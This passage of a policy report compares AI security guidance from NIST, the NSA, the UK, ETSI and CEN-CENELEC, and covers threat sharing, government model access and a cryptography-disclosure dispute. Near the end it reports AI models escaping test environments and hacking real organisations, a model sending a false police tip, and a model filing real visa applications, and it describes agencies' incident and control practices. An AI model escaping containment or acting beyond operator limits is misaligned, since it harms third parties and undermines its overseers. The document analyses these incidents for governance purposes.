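The taxonomy also gives outsiders a bigger role, as co-authors. Apostol Vassilev and Maia Hamin of NIST wrote it with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, Alie Fordyce of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Co-authors can change a document's structure while that is still easy, whereas people who comment on a finished draft usually have to work within it.

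### How the NSA writes guidance

The NSA's main product for the public is the co-sealed information sheet, a short guide that several agencies issue under their seals, with one agency leading. The announcements do not invite comments, and they name the agencies but not the people who wrote the guide or the companies they consulted. The NSA says it works with industry and universities, so developers may well see drafts, but there is no public record of what they asked for or whether they got it.

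NSA (2024) announced *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the first guide from its AI centre, on 15 April 2024. Its partners were CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guide is mainly for owners of national security systems and for defence contractors that run AI built by someone else. The agencies advise them to check with digital signatures or checksums that nobody has altered a model, run it in a hardened container or virtual machine, test it again after any change, and isolate the storage that holds its weights. Apart from isolating the weights, these steps are close to what a careful company would do with any software from outside.

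The May 2025 data guide (NSA, 2025) lists three kinds of risk: flaws in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Drift means that the data a model receives in use gradually diverges from its training data, which can happen without any attacker. According to Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards*, the guide makes ten recommendations. One is to digitally sign each trusted version of a dataset, so that a later change to even one document can be detected. A signature cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher signed, so the guide's advice to record where data came from also matters. Canada co-sealed the first guide, but no Canadian agency is listed on this one.

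The NSA's output then sped up. Its public lists of advisories and guidance contain these later documents on AI security:

| Date | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AI in operational technology, the systems that run machinery and industrial plants |
| March 2026 | The AI supply chain |
| April 2026 | AI agents |
| May 2026 | Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data |
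| September 2026 | Distillation campaigns by Chinese AI companies |
| October 2026 | Incidents during AI training and testing |

None of these is a guide to AI data centres. The March document comes closest because it counts infrastructure and hardware as part of the supply chain, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The NSA does not always lead. Australia's cyber agency led the guide on agents, which the NSA joined, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*.

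Congress wrote the NSA's AI centre into law in 2024, according to Lawfare. In December 2025 it went further, using the annual defence act to require the NSA's director to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The director must also identify the parts of the supply chain that would help such a state most. Under the provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), researchers and companies may take part voluntarily, and the director may provide computing power for the work.

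The law lets the director issue the guidance in classified or unclassified form and decide who receives it. Nothing in the NSA's public list up to late November 2026 is clearly this guidance. The NSA may not have finished it, or may have shared it only with people who hold security clearances.

### Do the documents fit together?

NIST designed its documents for different purposes. A developer worried about poisoned training data could use the taxonomy to learn how the attack works, the profile to see which security outcomes it threatens, and an overlay to find specific controls. The overlay team used the taxonomy's 2025 edition to identify attacks on predictive AI.

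The NSA also uses some of NIST's work. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the March 2026 guide maps its risks to the NIST taxonomy. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which refers to items in the Cybersecurity Framework throughout.

The data-centre draft is the exception. Its 50 references include six Wikipedia articles and a post by Anthropic about distillation, but not the taxonomy, the profile, the AI overlays or any NSA guide. Guo and Tomlinson may know this work, since much of it comes from their agency. But a data-centre operator who reads only their draft would not learn that NIST is already writing controls for AI developers.

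NIST wants the AI overlays to cover components such as training data and model weights. Guo and Tomlinson intend to base their future guidelines on the supercomputer overlay, which covers the storage where a developer would keep the same files. A developer with its own data centre could end up with two sets of controls for one copy of the weights. This is only a nuisance if the two sets agree, but if they differ on who may copy the weights or what to log, the developer has to choose which to follow, and an auditor may choose the other.

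Advice on AI agents already overlaps. The NSA has put its name to guides on agents and on the protocol that many agents use, NIST plans an overlay, and the taxonomy covers attacks on agents. Operators who need to secure an agent now can use the NSA guides, while NIST has not yet drafted its overlay.

### Speed, openness and secrets

In 2026 the NSA published documents on the supply chain, agents and the Model Context Protocol within ten weeks. NIST has worked on its Cyber AI Profile for more than a year and a half since the concept paper. This comparison makes the NSA look somewhat faster than it was, because nobody outside the agency knows when it began drafting. The NSA also started slowly, publishing its data guide 13 months after its first AI guide. In 2024 it planned guidance on model security and model testing, among other topics, but its lists since May 2025 include no guide devoted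 to either.

Public comments and agency approval both delay NIST's guidance. Pillitteri said in May that the profile still needed agency approval before its release. NIST has tried to save time by issuing the overlays one at a time, so staff can apply what they learn from one to the next. Pillitteri admits that NIST's standards cannot keep pace with AI, and wants the standards to help companies build on the security they already have.

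The delay gives NIST a chance to correct mistakes before anyone depends on a document. For example, the data-centre draft contains a figure without a unit and a claim that zero trust stops the theft of a model, and any reader could have written in about either. The NSA revises some of its publications, but its readers normally see a mistake only after the guide is official. NIST's open process also leaves a public record, which the NSA's guides lack. Anyone can see that people objected to the profile's priorities and which alternatives NIST considered.

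The process is open, but a small laboratory may not have the staff to attend even one session, let alone all of them, as some companies can. The people who know most about attacks also often cannot describe them in public, because the information is classified or would embarrass their employer.

The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers, which should give it an advantage in writing security guidance, but little of that knowledge is visible in its public guides. Signing datasets and checking models for changes are sensible measures, but a university researcher without a clearance could have recommended them. Secret reports may have influenced which measures the NSA chose, but readers cannot tell which ones respond to real attacks and which are general good practice, a distinction that would help companies with limited budgets choose among them.

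The title of the September 2026 advisory accuses AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against US developers, while NIST's drafts describe distillation only as a technique. The NSA keeps some guidance behind a login that requires a defence department identity card, so most developers' staff cannot read it. One of these restricted documents is about securing Amazon's S3, a popular object storage service where a developer might keep its training data.

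The October incident practices partly combine the two agencies' approaches. NIST supplied the framework, the NSA contributed its name and its knowledge of threats, and the agencies issued the result as a finished version 1.0 for companies to follow voluntarily. They have not yet done the same for data centres. The Action Plan made the intelligence community one of the leaders of that work, but the NSA is not listed on the workshop agenda or as an author of the draft. If its staff have advised Guo and Tomlinson in private, the operators who commented on the draft could not tell which parts reflect what the NSA has seen.

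## How do allied governments and international standards bodies take part?

Allied cyber agencies put their seals on many of the NSA's guides, but a government can have more influence by writing its own text and taking it to a standards body. The UK did so in 2025 with its voluntary code on AI security, which became a European Standard in just over ten months with almost no change to the requirements. The cybersecurity standard that supports the EU's AI Act has taken longer. The European Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023, and this one was still a draft in October 2026.

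### From a British code to a European Standard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed them. The British science and technology department drafted a code that built on the guidelines and sought public views on it from May to August 2024. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents supported the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Those figures cover only people who chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of what AI companies in general think.

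The final code of 31 January 2025 has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal and contain 72 numbered provisions. About two-thirds of the provisions use "shall", which marks a requirement, and the rest use "should", which marks a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only organisations that decide to follow it.

The code gives most of the duties to three groups: developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy it in their own infrastructure; and data custodians, who decide who may use the data and keep it intact. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot is both a developer and a system operator. The code also covers end-users, mainly to protect them, though they share the duty to guard sensitive data.

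One principle, "Secure your infrastructure", mostly covers software and procedures. Developers and system operators have to review who can reach their models and data, and prepare for incidents. Developers also have to limit attacks through their public interfaces and keep development work in a separate environment. None of the provisions mentions accelerators or firmware. A cloud provider that only rents out machines has no direct duties, though the code recommends that the provider's customers sign contracts that support compliance.

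The UK then submitted the code to ETSI, which published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To become a European Standard, the text needed approval from national standards bodies. They considered it from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223 on the last day. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says that the consultation reached industry, governments and academics through national bodies in more than 30 countries.

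The consultation changed very little. ETSI (2025) counted 13 principles and 72 provisions in the April specification, and the final standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same number of each. No provision in the British code changed from a requirement to a recommendation or the reverse.

The differences are mostly in the definitions. For example, ETSI changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and removed a reference to British data-protection guidance. System operators now include firms responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, so a contractor that only keeps a deployed model running may have new duties. ETSI also added notes on how the groups it defines relate to the legal roles in the AI Act. It left a reference to "the voluntary Code" in one definition, apparently by mistake.

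The larger change is the document's new status, which gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. For now, companies can still choose whether to follow it, but a hospital in Portugal and a bank in Poland can cite the same text in their contracts. ETSI expects this to lower the cost of compliance but gives no figures.

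techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the British government plans to update its own code to match the standard. That should be easy, since the two are nearly identical.

### A British supercomputer and an older framework

Operators in the UK can also use an older framework, the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. Tom Green of the University of Bristol discussed it at NIST's July workshop. The university runs Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer with more than 5,000 Nvidia accelerators.

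The NCSC wrote that framework for organisations that run essential services, such as electricity and water, and government departments now use it too. It lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve without prescribing how to achieve them. An assessor uses a set of indicators to judge whether the organisation has achieved each outcome fully, partly or not at all. The outcomes cover staff, suppliers, detection and recovery as well as technology, which is useful for a university whose machine serves many outside research groups.

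The framework is general, so it also leaves much to the operator's judgement. For example, one outcome is that an organisation wipes equipment that holds important data before reusing it. Bristol has to decide whether an accelerator counts as reused equipment when one researcher's job ends and another's begins. NIST's supercomputer overlay has a sentence on clearing accelerators that settles the question, so an operator can use the British framework for the organisation and the American overlay for the machine.

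### The standard behind the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist cyberattacks, but it does not list the technical measures. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies with a joint committee on AI, to set these out in standards. Once they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and can list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Regulators then presume that a company that follows this "harmonised standard" has met the corresponding legal requirements.

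EN 304 223 does not have that status. ETSI says the standard can support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, and it may well help a company prepare. The company would still have to show regulators separately that it had complied with the Act.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the standards and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Most of those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

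In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also agreed that if the public enquiry on a draft standard goes well, they can publish it without a final vote (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They will deal with comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. This saves time, but they may publish mistakes that readers have already reported. They call the measure exceptional and temporary.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, came out in May 2026. The German standards body DIN's page for the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), gives 15 July as the end of the enquiry. By October, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the harmonised standards for the Act, which covers quality management.

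CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) covers five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and to limit the damage. It also has a chapter on testing. If a particular technique isn't feasible, a company can use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

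The draft of the new European standard does not cover ordinary infrastructure security. CEN and CENELEC say it remains necessary but leave it to existing standards. The Foundation for American Innovation found that those standards fit AI training poorly. A company could therefore follow the new standard in full and still have unprotected firmware in its servers.

Another part of the AI Act applies more directly to AI infrastructure. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. But by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write a standard for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a code of practice, which does not give them the presumption of conformity.

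Outsiders have also complained about how CEN and CENELEC work. One complainant questioned the Commission about their transparency rules and the mix of experts on their AI committee, then went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to act, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Price is a smaller obstacle. DIN sells copies of the cybersecurity draft from €149.80, while ETSI's standard and NIST's drafts are free to download.

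### ISO/IEC and the Coalition for Secure AI

The UK still has a national member in CEN and CENELEC, although it has left the EU. The US has no member in either but can vote in ISO and IEC, so the joint work of ISO and IEC is a better place for American and European experts to agree on a text. The two most relevant joint committees are one for information security and one for AI.

The security committee's main project in this area is ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC cited it in May 2026, but they took their definition of a data poisoning attack from it, with small changes. Shared definitions help engineers on both sides of the Atlantic know they are discussing the same attack. Because ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, it will not give auditors a list of requirements to check.

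AI companies also have their own forum, the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and others founded in July 2024. It is a project of OASIS, a standards body best known for software and data formats. Members work on the AI supply chain, tools for defenders, risk governance and the secure design of AI agents. They have also published guidance on signing models so that users can detect tampering.

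The coalition includes several of the companies that had no speakers at NIST's workshop, so it can draw on engineers who secure the largest training runs. Its members also stand to benefit from advice that suits their own products, and its guidance is voluntary. However, that guidance could become a formal standard, because OASIS has a process for turning industry projects into standards and has taken some of its work, including the OpenDocument file format, to ISO/IEC.

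### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It does not cover a model that only selects targets for an air force, whether the air force or a private contractor runs it. If a company sells the same model to a civilian border agency or a hospital, the civilian use can bring it under the Act.

Defence ministries may still use the European standards. CEN and CENELEC say that prEN 18282 can also apply to systems that are not high-risk under the Act, and ETSI's standard has no military exclusion. But a ministry that wants suppliers to follow either standard has to require it by contract, because the presumption of conformity does not benefit a supplier that has no duty under the Act.

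This makes a common standard for civilian and military AI harder to agree on. The experts writing the EU's standard are working to a civilian law and have little reason to plan for an attack by a hostile intelligence service. Allied governments can add stricter rules for their own secret systems, but a supplier to several of them may then face different extra rules in each country.

### How the US tries to gain influence

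In 2024 the Enduring Security Framework, a government and industry working group led by the NSA and CISA, published *Recommendations for Increasing U.S. Participation and Leadership in Standards Development*. The group wanted more American experts to help write standards.

The British case supports that aim, because the UK brought ETSI a complete text and got nearly all of it adopted. Anyone who wanted a stricter rule probably had the best chance in the summer of 2024, when the British government was still asking for views. By September 2025, an American chip maker with an objection would have needed to persuade a European national standards body to raise it. Some ETSI members may still have influenced the text by commenting on the British drafts.

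Since then, the US government has made standards more of a priority. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the US to use its position in standards bodies to counter Chinese influence. That year, NIST also began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it prepares with public input and then hands to a standards body. The UK did something similar with its code. But NIST chose documentation and testing as its first topics, and has left data-centre security to the much slower process that began with Guo and Tomlinson's analysis.

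Governments can also make joint promises without a standards body. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it offers engineers much less guidance on securing a server than any of the standards do.

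### One requirement in three texts

A company might worry that so many documents contradict one another. Protecting model weights is a good test, because almost every text on AI security covers it. The British code and ETSI's standard have identical wording on this point, so they count as one text here.

| Text | Requirement or advice | Kind of theft it addresses | How an auditor could test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
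| ETSI, EN 304 223 | "Proportionate protections" if the weights could be confidential | Any | Only after agreeing on what is proportionate |
| CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Measures against attacks on confidentiality, from prevention to limiting damage | Mainly reconstructing a model from its answers | Try to extract the model through its public interface |
| NSA, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Isolate the storage that holds the weights | Copying the file | Try to reach the storage from another machine |

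These texts do not conflict. A developer could isolate its storage, test whether outsiders can reconstruct the model, and record why it considers the result proportionate. But compliance with one is poor evidence of compliance with another. A company could pass every extraction test and still keep its weights on a server where hundreds of employees can read them.

Vocabulary causes more conflict. In NIST's catalogue, a control is any security requirement. In the CEN-CENELEC draft, it is a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack, not one that prevents or detects the attack. An American supplier that sends a European customer its "list of controls" may be promising prevention and detection measures that the customer doesn't realize are included.

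ETSI has tried to reduce the confusion by mapping its standard to the AI Act, Singapore's AI security guidelines and NIST's Cyber AI Profile. A mapping can show where two provisions cover the same subject, which can save a company from collecting the same evidence twice, but the company still has to check whether one provision is stricter. The NIST mapping may need revision once NIST finishes the profile.

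## How do companies and governments share threats, incidents and model access?

Standards take years to change, so companies and governments also need ways to exchange urgent information. In the United States, agencies warn companies about foreign hackers, developers let agencies test models before release, and companies report incidents to the government. But secrecy rules delay the warnings, developers worry that testing will hold up a release, and a company's candid incident report may be used against it in a lawsuit.

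### How an agency passes on a secret

Suppose the NSA learns from intercepted messages that foreign hackers plan to alter the firmware in one cloud provider's servers. It cannot simply phone the provider's head of security, because Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets conditions for access to classified information. An agency must first find the head of security eligible, normally after a background investigation. The head of security must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information to help with authorised government work. The conversation must also take place in a suitably secure room. Even then, the head of security may be unable to warn the engineers who look after the servers, because they have no clearances.

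The agency can instead write an unclassified version. Officials remove anything that would reveal how they got the information, and the agency that collected the intelligence has to agree to the release. The provider might then get a list of suspicious internet addresses, which any engineer can block, but no explanation of who is behind them or why blocking them is urgent. Under the order's emergency exception, an agency head can authorise disclosure of classified information to people without clearances when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

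### Which channels operate today?

The NSA works with companies mainly through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. In October 2026 the NSA was still advertising the centre's partnerships and its free services for defence contractors, despite the reported reorganisation. An AI developer with no military work would have to rely on the partnerships.

CISA deals with a wider range of companies. In January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, named after the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its program for planning with industry. The playbook has checklists of what to include when reporting an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and it explains what CISA does with the report. Companies can still use the checklists, but CISA staff have to act on the reports. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that the agency is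 now rolling back services that support critical infrastructure.

The AI Action Plan proposed a dedicated information-sharing centre for AI, similar to those that banks and electricity companies already have. Members report attacks to the centre, which warns the others, usually without naming the victim. The Department of Homeland Security, NIST's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House were to lead it. In its analysis of President Trump's June 2026 AI security order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy still described the sharing centre as a recommendation.

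The June order creates something similar, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches go out first. The Treasury had 30 days to form it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order left open who would take part and how it would work.

AI developers also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A presentation at a NIST workshop in May 2026 included a section on the forum's work, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The forum is probably the most established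 channel that deals only with AI. But the agreement is between members, so a small cloud provider that hosts a member's model might not receive any of this information.

### What protects a company that shares?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for sharing threat information. It shields a company from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's method or a security flaw, if the company first removes personal information unrelated to the threat. It also lets competitors exchange this information without breaking antitrust law. Reports to the government under the Act are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, unlike comments on a NIST draft.

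The protection has gaps. When a company reports to the government, the Act generally protects it from lawsuits only if the report goes through the Department of Homeland Security, so a company that tells only the NSA may have less protection. Congress wrote the Act to address attacks, and it is less clear whether a report about a model that misbehaves without any attacker would qualify. Congress also let the Act lapse in October 2025 and revived it temporarily that November, so a company's lawyers have to check that it is in force before relying on it.

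### Who gets to test a model before release?

Agencies want early access to models because they cannot easily judge new capabilities from outside. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was trying to catch up.

In November 2024 NIST's AI centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to pool the government's expertise. Its first members came from the defence, energy and homeland-security departments and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. Members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If a model might help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, the centre can ask weapons scientists to judge its answers. More than ten agencies were taking part by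 May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce coordinates the government's testing but does not give any agency the right to demand access to a model.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a larger role. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified process within 60 days for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and related tasks. By the same deadline, they were to create a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to the strongest models, which the order calls "covered frontier models".

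The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The decision depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The TRAINS agencies could still test it.

The measuring process is a benchmark, a set of tasks on which testers score every model the same way. The order does not describe the tasks, but cyber benchmarks usually ask a model to find flaws in software or break into a practice network. The agencies set a threshold, and they may share a model's assessment with its developer "as appropriate". Because the tasks are secret, developers cannot train a model on them, and the NSA can include techniques that it does not want foreign hackers to learn. But secrecy also means that a developer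 cannot predict whether its next model will be covered, and outside researchers cannot check whether the benchmark measures anything useful.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The public may have to wait longer for access.

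A draft of the order allowed an access period of up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also doesn't define "access". Officials could send questions to a model on the developer's own servers or receive a copy of the weights. A copy would let them test the model without the developer watching, but it would also create a second place from which the weights could be stolen. The order does require appropriate measures to protect confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and to guard against insider threats.

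### What does "voluntary" mean?

Formally, a developer can refuse to give the government access to a model. The order states that its section on model access does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The House Republican Policy Committee's one-page summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the aim as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models.

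Others doubt that the framework will stay voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the procedures behind it, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and the review period before release. The full title of the firm's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) refers to "mandatory implications". A developer that hopes to sell to the government may not feel free to refuse its requests.

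By late August the NSA was openly asking for more than the order covers. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

VandeHei (2026) makes the strongest claim in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several", and comparing this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, some developers are treating the government's opinion as binding, regardless of the order's terms. VandeHei does not name the models or say who supplied this information, so it is hard to tell whether officials blocked a release or persuaded a company to delay one.

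### What should a developer do after an incident?

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Some of the companies' own researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. NIST, the NSA and CISA responded in October with ten voluntary practices in five stages:

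| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | Set up technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

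NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. It counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself. If an attacker tricks an agent with a malicious prompt, the agencies regard the resulting actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

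The agencies also define near-misses as events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable risk of one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that these are especially informative because a series of them can reveal something that nearly fails all the time, whereas an accident reveals a failure once.

#### Telling the people affected

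Before a developer can report an incident, it has to notice that its model has affected someone. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. According to Hoefer, the police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report it.

NIST, the NSA and CISA want developers to give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents, since a victim may notice one before the developer does. Such a channel would have helped in Philadelphia only if the police had realised that an AI model had sent the tip. Better monitoring by the developer would have been more useful there.

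#### Telling the government

In another case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

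The October practices provide channels for sending incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. A White House task force on AI said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for flagging them. The task force's statement does not create a legal duty by itself, and the practices are still voluntary.

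A pending rule under a 2022 law would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed its September target and was still awaiting White House review in November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). It deals with cyberattacks on essential services, so it would do little about a model that submits unwanted forms.

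*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter system for AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the release is acceptable. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then demand information about the cause. Officials would learn much more than they do under a voluntary system, but the deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the problem.

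#### Telling the public

Hoefer makes a good case that incident reports are useful to many others besides the company involved. Testers can look for the same behaviour in other models, standards bodies can see which precautions worked, and insurers can learn which controls reduce losses.

The most useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. It is also the most damaging to the company, because a plaintiff or prosecutor would want those details. Hoefer notes that researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, have recommended ways to encourage early and candid reporting. As a compromise, the developer could give the agencies a full account in confidence and publish a shorter one. That would work better if Congress clarified that the 2015 Act covers control incidents.

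NIST accepts that much of this work is unfinished. More than 400 people attended its May workshop on AI incidents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed information sharing as an area for further work, along with how to divide duties among a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user.

### The dispute over cryptographic weaknesses

Sometimes the information a company has to share is itself dangerous. While testing what their unreleased models could do in the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet users rely on. Neither company has named the affected algorithms, so operators cannot tell how much the weaknesses matter for AI infrastructure, which uses cryptography to protect links between data centres, check firmware and sign attestation reports.

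The companies had been discussing the matter privately with the government since the summer, with Google involved to a lesser extent, according to VandeHei. None had broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. The agency also wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Both accounts could be partly true, since a pause in one narrow field would hardly slow AI as a whole.

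The government's public warnings were confusing too. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described the companies' discoveries as "a significant threat" to the cryptography that guards sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. A security manager who read both would have known to move to newer cryptography, but not how quickly.

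In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which describe newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

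There are good reasons to keep a mathematical weakness in cryptography secret. Fixing it may mean replacing the cryptography in every system that uses it, which takes years, whereas a software company can often patch a flaw in a few days. An attacker who learned the method could start using it much sooner. Replacement also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later. Even if an announcement gives no details, rivals learn that there is a weakness to find.

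Some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work, VandeHei reports, and the companies are responsible for their own security. Limiting the research to a small team leaves fewer people to bribe and fewer machines to break into. Pausing the research protects it even better, because there are no new results to steal.

By contrast, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If friendly researchers stop trying, hostile ones will continue, and defenders will learn of weaknesses later. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster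 Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), Goldwasser did not think the findings showed that current encryption was failing, but wanted organisations to prepare faster. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells cryptographic technology, though the argument does not depend on that.

The two sides agree on more than the talk of a pause suggests, since careful disclosure is compatible with keeping the methods secret for now, as the companies have done. They disagree about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. Goldwasser's case for continuing is stronger, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and a third team could presumably do the same. The case for a pause would be stronger if officials had reason to believe that the companies' security was too weak to protect the results, and the NSA may know something about this that it cannot say in public. The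 NSA also has an interest of its own, because it collects foreign communications and could use a weakness that few others know about, though no public evidence shows that this influenced its request.

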